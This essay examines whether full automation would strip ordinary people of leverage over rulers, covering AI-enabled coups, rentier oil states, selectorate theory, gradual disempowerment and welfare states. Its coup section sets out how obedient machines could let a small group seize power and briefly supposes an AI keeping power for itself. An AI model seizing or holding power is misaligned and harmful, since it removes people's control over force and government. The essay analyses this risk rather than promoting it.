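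Tanks drove into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin's side. The plotters planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August with the help of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, but Alpha's officers refused to go in and several army commanders stalled. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The next day the defence minister ordered the troops to withdraw, and the coup collapsed.

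The plotters had more than enough weapons to take the parliament, but they needed a long chain of people to use them. Each person had to decide whether to attack fellow citizens for leaders who might soon be in prison. Even an officer who wasn't especially brave could get in the way by asking for clearer orders or waiting to see what the next unit did.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan explain this partly by arguing that soldiers and police are more willing to change sides when they are not under attack. Campaigns that won over members of the security forces were far more likely to succeed. Some of these defections may have been a result of success rather than a cause,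 since soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

An officer's refusal to obey often fails to stop a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The leadership removed him, and other units opened fire.

It is also unclear which soldiers are most likely to refuse. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription protects democracies from coups, although the American general George C. Marshall called the citizen-soldier the guarantee against an army falling into the hands of schemers. The Alpha officers who refused to storm the parliament were career KGB men. On this evidence, the need for human soldiers probably protects people whether those soldiers are conscripts or volunteers.

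### When fewer people have to agree

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson's interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters have always needed other people to carry out their orders. If machines can do this instead, fewer people have to agree before anyone can use force.

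Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through twenty commanders, each with a one in ten chance of refusing and so stopping it. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 12 per cent of the time. If machines that always obey replace eighteen of them, that rises to 81 per cent. These figures are invented, and real refusals tend to cluster because commanders watch one another. A single refusal also rarely stops the whole operation, as Xu's case shows. Still, a plotter generally faces less risk when an order needs the consent of two people rather than twenty.

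Hibbard (2015) gave an early version of this warning in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers", and he considered this a greater long-term risk than weapons that hit the wrong people. He did not assume that leaders were planning this, but he thought citizens should judge robot armies as security planners judge threats, by an opponent's capabilities as well as its intentions.

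The same reasoning applies to officials. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the control people exercise deliberately, for example by voting, from the control they have because economies and states cannot run without them. A clerk who warns a neighbour about a raid, or who loses a file on purpose, has the second kind, and would no longer have it if software kept the files. Kulveit and colleagues add that past regimes, however cruel, still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. But a regime can survive such a failure for a long time. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

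### Can machines and institutions replace the refusing soldier?

One reply is that engineers could build machines that reject unlawful orders. Hibbard himself thought that AI systems that chose their actions according to human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. Such machines might be more reliable than soldiers, who can be swayed by bribes or threats to their families.

It is hard to build a machine that can tell which orders are lawful, and to control who can change its rules. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice-president had taken over under the constitution. A machine that checked only for a valid signature might have accepted their orders. A better one would have had to determine during the crisis whether he was really too ill, while the plotters controlled most of the official information. And if the defence ministry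 can update the software, it can reverse the machine's refusal more easily than it could change an officer's conscience.

Another safeguard is to divide control, so that a robot force could act at home only with the approval of several bodies, such as the government, a court and a parliamentary committee. This would put some people back into the chain of command after automation had removed them. It would work only if each body could withhold its approval, so no single office could be allowed to appoint all the members, override the software or keep a separate force. Hibbard wanted the public to be able to inspect how AI systems are designed and managed, and outsiders would need that kind of access to check that control was divided in practice.

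Humans also have to maintain and supply the equipment, at least for now. The people who make drone batteries and spare parts could go on strike, but a strike takes weeks to have an effect. A government with a few thousand charged drones in a warehouse could clear a square of protesters in one night, before parts ran short. Strikes would therefore work better against a long occupation or a civil war than against a sudden seizure of power. Full automation would remove this leverage, because machines would then do the repairs too.

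A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter but not a reckless one, and if the AI kept power for itself, the population would be no better off.

### How far armies have automated

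Armies have found it much easier to automate parts of a battle than to do without soldiers. By 2025, small drones had become a leading cause of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Yet both governments kept looking for more men. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and Ukraine lowered its minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in April 2024. Most drones had human pilots, and other people had to hold ground, move supplies and repair the machines.

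Conscription has also been returning to parts of Europe. Lithuania brought it back in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2024. Germany passed a law in December 2025 that kept service voluntary but required young men to complete a questionnaire about their willingness to serve. This return fits awkwardly with Onorato and colleagues' history, which implies that large armies will become less useful as long-range weapons improve. Precision weapons may let a great power fight a weaker enemy with few troops, but when both sides have them in large numbers, a war can still depend on manpower. If so, cheap drones could prolong the need for human soldiers in wars between states for some time.

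A January 2023 US Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve every shot, which leaves considerable room for automation.

Conscription and battlefield losses are a poor guide to policing, because the people a government polices usually have no drones of their own. Surveillance is the easiest part of policing to automate. Hibbard predicted in 2015 that police cameras with face recognition would spread, and that a public afraid of crime and terrorism would generally accept them. Such cameras let a small staff watch a large city, but officers still have to make the arrests. A government that knew in advance where a protest would gather might need far fewer officers, and could choose those least likely to refuse orders.

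## What ties the powerful to the welfare of ordinary people

Ordinary people's work and armed service are only two of the reasons the powerful look after them. The third premise is that much of this care comes from need, so it covers the other reasons too. Leverage is anything that lets ordinary people harm the powerful or withhold a benefit from them. Full automation would destroy some sources of leverage and leave others formally intact.

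| Source | How it works today | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Workers can strike or move to a rival employer | Removed |
| Taxes | Governments live largely on what people earn and spend | Removed, once machine profits can fund the state |
| Military and police service | Soldiers and officers can refuse orders | Removed |
| Consumer spending | Customers can boycott a company | Weakened, because people have less to spend |
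| Revolt | Crowds can block, damage or seize property | Weakened, perhaps to nothing, if machines guard the property |
| Votes | A majority can dismiss the government | Left alone in law |
| Legal rights | Courts can order a government or company to pay | Left alone in law |
| Sympathy | Some powerful people want others to live well | Left alone |

The table includes sympathy because it is the one reason for support that doesn't depend on people being useful. It is not really leverage, because the people who need it can't withhold it.

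Votes and legal rights are less secure than they appear in the table, because they depend on the other sources for enforcement. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. After full automation it would risk far less, even if the constitution were unchanged.

The economist Mancur Olson used a story about bandits to explain why rulers who live off taxes have a reason to look after the people they tax. A bandit who roams the country takes everything he finds. A bandit who settles down and robs the same village every year gets more if he leaves the villagers enough to plant the next crop and protects them from other bandits. He looks after them because he lives off their harvest, and he would lose that reason if he found a richer source of income.

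### What a revolt is worth

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of how the fear of revolt restrains the rich. Acemoglu (2026) presents the basic version in his MIT lecture slides, *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*. In it, a rich minority rules and receives a share *θ* of all income. The poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share *µ* of the economy's output, and the poor divide the rest among themselves.

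Without a revolt or any help from the rich, the poor have 1 − *θ* of the original output. After a revolt they have 1 − *µ*. Revolt therefore pays when

*θ* > *µ*

which means that the rich receive a larger share of income than a revolt would destroy. The rich know this, so they hand over just enough to make revolt not worth the trouble. Ignoring the waste that taxes cause, that is *θ* − *µ* of output.

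Before automation, the invented country has ten million people and an output of $400 billion. If the ten thousand families receive the 40 per cent that does not go to wages, everyone else lives on about $24,000 a head. A revolt that destroyed 30 per cent of output would leave $28,000 a head, so the families can prevent it by handing over $4,000 a head, or 10 per cent of output. If a revolt would destroy 40 per cent or more, they do not need to hand over anything.

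After automation, output is $4 trillion and wages are 1 per cent of it, or $4,000 per person. Upkeep still costs $15,000 per person, and bare subsistence costs $6,000.

| Share of output a revolt would destroy | Income per head after a revolt | Payment per head needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | $280,000 | $276,000 |
| 90 per cent | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| 97 per cent | $12,000 | $8,000 |
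| 99 per cent | $4,000 | Nothing |

Automation by itself would therefore give the poor more reason to revolt, because they would have much more to win. Concessions fall below the cost of upkeep only when a revolt would destroy over 96 per cent of output. A revolt that is sure to fail has the same effect on concessions as one that destroys everything, because the poor would gain nothing from either. If robot guards could defeat any uprising, the families would not need to concede anything, and people would be left with wages below subsistence.

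Acemoglu's model also lets the rich use repression, which costs them a share of their income. Before automation, the concession in the example costs the families a quarter of their income, so they would choose repression only if it cost less. After automation, when a revolt would destroy 30 per cent of output, the concession costs them about 70 per cent of their income, so they would prefer repression even if it cost them half. Acemoglu draws the same conclusion about democracy, which the rich resist more when inequality is high because voters would tax them more. In his model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.

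Threats of revolt also come and go. In 1381, with rebels in London, Richard II promised English peasants what they had asked for, then revoked their pardons soon after they had gone home. If uprisings are rare, the poor know that the rich will pay only in the occasional dangerous year, so even generous promises may not stop a revolt. The rich may then have to extend the vote, as in Ticchi and Vindigni's model of wartime promises. In either model, people have to secure their rights while they still have leverage, so a population that had become redundant would have to rely on the institutions it already had.

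The model probably exaggerates the power of the poor. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for concentrating on inequality and setting aside the difficulty of acting together. Each person who joins an uprising risks prison or death, but one more person rarely decides the outcome, and those who stay at home enjoy the benefits too. A whole population can therefore want a revolution that no one will start. Acemoglu and Robinson do treat this problem as one of the things that raise *µ*, and they note that revolutionaries have overcome it by promising participants land or other rewards. But if the problem is usually as severe as Apolte thinks, desperate poverty gives people very little leverage even before robots arrive.

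Some historical evidence supports the model. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tended to follow signs of a revolutionary threat. It also cites Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s to draw support away from the socialist party, which he also banned. Ingesson and colleagues' findings on conscription fit less well, because they suggest that the vote was given in exchange for military service rather than out of fear of armed men. Acemoglu mentions another possibility, that owners extended the vote because they profited from a better-educated workforce. Each explanation may be right for different countries. Under full automation, owners would have no use for educated workers or human soldiers, and fear of revolt would restrain them only if revolt could still succeed.

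### How many supporters a ruler needs

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors divide a country into three groups in their selectorate theory, which *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) applies to authoritarian rule. The residents are everyone who lives there. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, such as half the voters in a democracy or a few generals in a military dictatorship.

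A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash or mining licences, which only its members receive, or with public goods, such as clean air and honest courts, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend, and spending it on public goods would give each resident benefits worth $3,000. If the coalition has five million members, dividing the money would give each only $2,000, so public goods reward them better. If it has two thousand members, the ruler can give each of them $5 million. Everyone else then loses the courts and clean air, even though the budget is the same and the ruler is no crueller. In this example, the ruler switches to private goods when the coalition falls below about 3.3 million people.

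When the coalition is small compared with the selectorate, the ruler can also give each supporter less and keep the difference. Supporters stay loyal anyway because each knows that the ruler could easily replace them and that a rival who took power might not include them.

Full automation would shrink the coalition wherever its size depends on how many people a ruler needs to run the country. A dictator who now has to satisfy army officers, tax officials and power station managers might have to satisfy only the few people who can control the machines. But the size of a coalition also depends on the rules for choosing a ruler. If elections decide who governs, a government needs the support of about half the voters, whether or not they have jobs. The theory therefore predicts much worse outcomes for ordinary people in dictatorships than in democracies where elections still decide who governs.

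However, a large coalition doesn't guarantee that everyone is provided for. A government can give food and housing to some people and deny them to others, so economists don't class them as public goods. A party that needs 51 per cent of the vote could pay a generous income only to its own supporters, or only to citizens.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine apply similar reasoning to companies as well as governments. They argue that powerful actors look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. A state that taxes its citizens' work can raise more money by building schools, roads and reliable courts. Silicon Valley companies offer free meals and do their engineers' laundry because those engineers could leave for a competitor.

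AI that replaced human workers would remove the first reason. Building it takes a lot of capital, so a few companies and states would probably control it, and they would earn their income from the AI and from trading with one another. Companies would have no reason to hire people, and governments would get no return on educating them. A government that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind rivals that didn't. People without wages would have little power to demand anything, and at best they would depend on charity.

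The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people poorly. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and extracting it takes workers. AI would keep improving, and it could replace soldiers and officials too. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be a sign of the curse.

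They also respond to people who expect human services to survive. A government that gains nothing from an educated population, they say, has no incentive to fund schools, even though parents may well still prefer human teachers.

This shows why governments might stop training people for work, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to stop feeding people. Pensioners already get support partly because they vote, and AI would not directly take away anyone's vote. Drago and Laine think strong institutions could break the curse, and that doing so probably requires democracy.

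Drago and Laine cite research on ancient weapons to show that incentives shape societies in the long run. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so mass infantry replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell. If this account is right, it shows that a technology can spread power or concentrate it. It offers little evidence about how quickly institutions give way, which matters greatly to people who would have to live through the change.

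Laine argued in an earlier essay that capital would matter more after AGI. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because talented people are few, it is hard to recognise them without being talented oneself, and many care more about a mission than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began and gave it far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX achieved far more. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of the best researcher without needing an inspiring project to recruit them. The rich could then turn money into results directly, and people without money could no longer rise by being good at something.

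Laine was more worried about a static society than about hunger. He calculated that if American billionaires' wealth doubled sixteen times, 1 per cent of it could provide every person on Earth with $500,000. That increase of about 65,000 times would take a very long time at today's growth rates, but perhaps not with explosive AI-driven growth. Owners that rich would need only a little sympathy to provide for everyone, but nobody could make them give even the 1 per cent.

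### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine write mainly about the incentives of powerful people and organisations. Kulveit and colleagues also write about economies, cultures and states that no one controls as a whole, and they make six claims.

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
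3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can use its profits to change the law, and the new law can raise its profits.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

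The second claim matters most for the argument about need. Kulveit and colleagues say people rarely notice implicit control because no one has ever seen a society without it. For example, governments that wanted to compete economically had to educate their people, who then demanded more rights. Kulveit and colleagues credit this with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations, without any official having to intend it.

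In their account, AI would provide the state's revenue and staff its security forces, so a government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The government could also use AI to detect a protest movement before it grew large enough to be a threat. AI systems might come to draft laws, interpret them and decide cases. A citizen would still have the right to appeal against a decision to stop her payments, but she and the judge might each need another AI to explain the rule. Elections and parliaments could continue, with politicians approving laws they no longer understood.

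Officials might adopt these systems without wanting to weaken anyone's rights. AI is cheaper than clerks, doesn't take bribes and doesn't build a power base of its own. A minister who refused to use it would have to justify having slower courts and a weaker army than a neighbouring country that did.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could create a new danger. People would regain some of their spending power, but the state would gain leverage over them because they would depend on it for nearly everything while it no longer depended on their taxes. That is a good reason to care how a government makes the payments and who could stop them, but hardly a reason to leave people without an income.

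*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, like a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection has some force. If progress stopped while people still did a tenth of essential work, those workers could still strike, and everyone would have time to rebuild their institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues are describing what happens if AI replaces people, and an interruption would delay that replacement without showing that it was harmless.

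*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from the loss of power. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence on machines need not lead to that. A company director may depend completely on accountants whose work she can't follow, but she keeps control as long as she can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that a society couldn't replace its AI systems in the same way. They offer plausible reasons, such as competition between states, but don't measure how likely this is.

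### Votes, courts and conscience

Votes and legal rights do not depend on having a job, and a billionaire has only one vote. If most adults lost their jobs, people who wanted generous support would have a large majority. This is the simplest objection to the third premise, and in a well-run democracy it may be the best one.

A model in Acemoglu's lectures helps to show when democracy would fail to protect the welfare of ordinary people. In the model, a small elite can spend money on influence outside elections, such as by lobbying or bribery. Democracy gives ordinary citizens an advantage, but each member of the elite responds by spending more. In the basic version, the extra spending cancels the advantage exactly, so the elite is as likely to get its way as under dictatorship. It gets its way more often when it has fewer members, who can coordinate more easily, and when each dollar buys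 more influence. AI could create both conditions, because a few people could own most of it and it could make influence much cheaper.

The result changes if democratic rules limit how much political influence money can buy. The elite then gets its way less often under democracy than under dictatorship, and democracy can last indefinitely if citizens' advantage is large enough. Laws on lobbying and media ownership may therefore matter as much as the right to vote.

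Persuading voters could cost an elite less than bribery. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval but can pay to shape what the majority wants. If AI makes this cheaper, a single elite has an incentive to keep the public closely divided so that it can shift the majority when it needs to. Competition between elites can reverse this incentive. The paper is a theoretical model, not evidence of what AI has done to any electorate, but it suggests that continued free elections would not prove that voters were still in control.

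Legal rights have a different source of support, because the rich need courts too. Owners of data centres want judges to enforce contracts and prevent theft, and a legal system that protects their shares also protects a pensioner's savings. This helps people who already own something, but it doesn't protect unemployment benefit, since parliament could abolish that and courts could still enforce property rights.

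Powerful people may also simply care about others. Many do, and automation would not make them stop. The more important uncertainty is whether their kindness would last without incentives or outside pressure to sustain it. A generous founder may leave the company to an indifferent heir, or a humane government may lose power to a harsher one. Drago and Laine consider what would happen if a single well-intentioned actor gained control of everything, and point out that no one could do anything if that actor or a successor became corrupt. They also argue that great wealth does not end greed or rivalry. However, supporting everyone in the invented country costs less than 4 per cent of output, so a ruler would not need to be exceptionally generous to pay for it.

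### Who would buy what the machines make?

Some people expect owners to support the public so that people can keep buying what the owners sell. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) warns that if automation reduces household income, consumer spending may fall and cause the economy to contract. Owners would therefore seem to need ordinary people as customers even if they don't need them as workers.

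Companies need buyers with money, but those buyers do not have to be workers. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income. When ordinary people in the invented country receive 1 per cent of output, they can buy $40 billion of goods. The ten thousand families receive the other $3.96 trillion, or $396 million each. They can eat only so much food, but they can also buy land, medical research, private armies or rockets. Drago and Laine suggest that they might want to colonise Mars or excavate the oceans.

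Machines also need supplies. A robot maker buys steel, the steelworks buys electricity, and the power company buys robots to build more power stations. Owners who want more capacity than their rivals can keep this trade going without selling any consumer goods. Governments can buy weapons and data centres in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might make a growing share of purchases themselves, with or without a human owner.

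Owners as a group would not get richer by paying people to shop. If they give the public $100 and the public spends it in their stores, they get the $100 back but have given away the goods. An individual supermarket chain could still gain, because it would make the sales while other owners paid most of the tax that funded the payments. Such companies might campaign for a basic income, and they would be useful allies until they closed or found richer customers.

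The argument from consumer demand is stronger during the transition. Factories built for a mass market can't quickly switch to rocket parts, and if owners save their new income instead of investing it, the economy could fall into a deep recession. Governments would then be under pressure to spend, and sending money to households is one of the fastest ways. But they could also end the recession by ordering data centres or missiles, so the need for demand doesn't by itself require them to support ordinary people.

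### Could AI strengthen citizens?

If AI does what its users ask, it could work for the public as well as for the powerful. It could read a thousand-page budget in seconds, help a tenant take her landlord to court, or find which officials had a stake in which contracts. It could also help people act together, which Apolte thinks they usually fail to do. A citizen might be far more willing to join a protest if a trusted system confirmed that a million others had committed to joining.

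Drago and Laine favour technology of this kind, and they want AI to help people start businesses and challenge those in power. But they doubt it will arrive in time for citizens to respond, because they expect AI to replace workers before it transforms how people coordinate or govern themselves. Ordinary people might also have to run their AI on servers owned by the companies they want to challenge, while the government would have more computing power and access to police records.

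Coordination only helps people who have something to withhold. A strike by ten million workers can bring down a government today, but after full automation, however well they organised, the government would lose nothing if none of them had jobs to walk out of. They would do better to use AI to defend their votes and legal rights, and to start while governments and companies still need them.

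## People who are already supported without being needed

Some governments already rely on income that their citizens do little to produce, and rich democracies support millions of people who will never work again. These cases are the best available test of the premises that powerful people look after others mostly because they need them, and that support is unreliable without that need. Oil states come closest to the world that pessimists fear, in which a few people control a source of wealth that takes very little labour to exploit.

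### Oil and political power

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, rather than on taxes on its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described such states in 1970, drawing largely on Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi stressed that only a few people in such a country produce the income, while the rest only share or spend it. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and subsidies, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. The intelligence curse extends this theory to AI.

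The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared countries' dependence on oil exports with their democracy scores five years later, allowing for income and several other factors. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

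Comparing countries in this way is risky, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in much more than oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore follows countries over time, with data going back to 1800. It plots resource income against democracy scores for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them and increase in nineteen, while the other twenty-six showed no clear pattern. In the paper's main regression, which covers 163 countries, more oil income was, if anything, associated with more democracy.

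In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and made two objections. First, Haber and Menaldo had compared the 53 countries only with their own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster. Second, the data mixed two very different periods. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts. By one estimate the paper cites, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

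From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as those producing at least $500 worth of oil per head. Andersen and Ross estimated that an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years if oil began to matter in 1984, but by only about 1 point if it began to matter in 1980. Other studies they cite suggest that oil helps dictatorships survive but does not, on average, weaken existing democracies.

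Andersen and Ross make the stronger case about the years since 1980, though they admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. If it did, oil wealth began to protect dictators only when it reached their treasuries. The closest parallel with AI would then be a dictatorship that owned its AI industry or taxed it heavily, rather than a democracy with rich AI companies.

### Why Oman built schools

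The evidence on democracy doesn't show how well oil states look after their people, because a government can deny people the vote and still feed them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Oil and gas brought each country slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

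Oil alone did not make Oman's rulers generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil money began to arrive in the 1960s, spent 75 per cent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education. He thought schools bred revolution, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then a Marxist movement was fighting him in the south and calling for the overthrow of the whole government, and a second group was organising in the cities.

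In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics more than doubled. Oil money also allowed Qaboos to keep spending heavily on the army without cutting anything else. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide in data since 1950. They compared each oil-rich country where a mass movement had threatened to take over the central government with a weighted mix of countries that had followed a similar path until then but faced no such threat. Fifteen years after the threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better public services do little to satisfy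 people who want their own country. Threats of revolution also did not consistently improve welfare in countries without oil, whose governments had less money to spend. The result seems to depend on left-wing movements, which demanded redistribution. Repression also increased in the threatened oil-rich countries, so people there got more schools and clinics but little influence.

These findings count against the idea that rulers support only people whose work they need, but also against relying on rulers' goodwill. Qaboos had strong reason to fear Omani rebels, even though he had little economic need for Omani workers. Under full automation, machines might find and defeat rebels before the rebellion gave a ruler any reason to build a school.

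Oman's welfare programmes have lasted about half a century since the rebellion ended, which is encouraging for people who worry that later rulers will go back on their promises. Eibl and Hertog attribute this to the support that welfare states build among the people who benefit, and to the risk that cuts would give opponents a cause to unite around. That risk had not entirely gone by February 2011, when protests spread to Oman and Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and a monthly payment for jobseekers.

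How much a ruler shares may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that handing over a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small part can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than grants to local governments.

### Four countries

The table compares Norway, Qatar, Equatorial Guinea and Botswana in 2019, before the pandemic and the energy crisis distorted their economies. The figures are rounded and come from the World Bank, the World Health Organization and Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights from 0 to 40. Government health spending is a better measure of how much a government supports its people than total public spending, which can also include palaces and roads that few people use.

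| Country | GDP per head | Government health spending, share of GDP | Deaths before age five, per thousand births | Political rights, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $76,000 | 9 per cent | 2 | 40 |
| Qatar | $62,000 | 2 per cent | 6 | 7 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $8,000 | Under 1 per cent | 80 | 0 |
| Botswana | $7,000 | 5 per cent | 40 | 28 |

Equatorial Guinea and Botswana had similar incomes, but Botswana's government spent a several times larger share of the economy on health, and half as many young children died there. Human Rights Watch reported in *Manna from Heaven?* (2017) that Equatorial Guinea's government had spent about 80 per cent of its budget on large building projects and, in the years with available figures, only 2 to 3 per cent on health and education.

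Norway and Botswana both had institutions that could restrain their leaders before they became rich. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when drillers struck oil in 1969. Botswana held elections before it became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit a year later. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue in *An African Success Story* (2003) that chiefs were already used to public criticism because of older Tswana assemblies. But Botswana is weaker evidence than Norway, because some studies cited by Andersen and Ross find that oil hinders democracy while other minerals do not. Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions. Its president took power in a coup in 1979, long before the oil boom, and for years relied on Moroccan troops to guard him.

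Qatar has never had that kind of democracy, so strong institutions cannot be the only route to generous support. It has very few citizens, only about a tenth of its population, and dividing GDP among them alone would give each more than $500,000 a year. Such a government can afford to be generous and still keep plenty for itself. But a small population is not enough. Equatorial Guinea has fewer people than Oman and roughly as much oil and gas income per head, yet it does not support its people as generously.

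The threat of revolt helps explain the rest. Eibl and Hertog find that waves of subversion after the Second World War also pushed other Arabian oil monarchies to expand welfare rapidly. Botswana's government paid for clinics without being forced to by a revolt, but it had to win elections. In each of the three better cases, ordinary people could threaten their rulers' position, at least when the programmes began. Four countries can't prove a general rule, but they fit the view that people can manage without being economically useful more easily than without any leverage.

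In *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell far below the Middle East average. It is very implausible about Saudi Arabia, where fewer than one child in a hundred dies before the age of five. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, found serious hardship in parts of the country in 2017, but not a destitute majority. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where a 2021 survey by a group of universities put about three quarters of the population in extreme poverty. That followed the collapse of an economy whose oil had once paid for generous welfare.

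### Who counts as entitled

Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues use as a model for life after automation, also shows that being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Its economy would stop within days without migrant workers but could do without most of its citizens' work. Yet citizens receive free health care and generous pensions, while most migrants get a wage and have to leave when their employment ends.

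Qatar needs migrant labour, but individual migrants have little leverage because an employer can send home a builder who complains and recruit another. Citizens can't be replaced like that, and the ruling family has to live among them. The law keeps the number of citizens small. An outsider must normally live in Qatar for 25 years before applying for citizenship, and the government may naturalise no more than fifty people a year.

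People can also lose their entitlement to support. Since 2024 the Kuwaiti government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. By deciding that they were not Kuwaitis, it could stop supporting them without abolishing the welfare state. A country made rich by AI could exclude people just as easily, and most of the world's population would be foreigners there from the start.

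Support can also shrink for those who remain entitled to it. Gulf governments have been introducing taxes and cutting subsidies. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris had to choose between different kinds of benefit and showed a clear, consistent order of preference. A government that knew this order could cut the least valued benefits first and avoid much of the public anger.

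### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Rich democracies support far more people without jobs than the Gulf monarchies do. In the United States, about 163 million of some 340 million people are employed. John Thomason, an editor at The Argument, makes this point in his introduction to *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. In that essay, Bruenig (2026) argues that governments already know how to look after people whom AI puts out of work.

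Bruenig notes that a market economy pays people for two things, their labour and the capital they own. But most capital belongs to a small minority, and at any given time a large part of the population can't work because they are too young, old or ill, or are caring for someone. Americans also move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Countries with good welfare states deal with these problems through taxes, unemployment benefits, child allowances, pensions and public health care, and Bruenig sees no reason why these policies should stop working if a computer program caused the job loss. To limit the concentration of wealth, he would add more public ownership and targeted taxes on companies. He also doubts that a few AI companies could take most of the national income, because customers can easily switch between hundreds of competing models.

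*We may miss the sweatshops*, another article in The Argument, points out that automation would also weaken the old objection that generous benefits discourage work.

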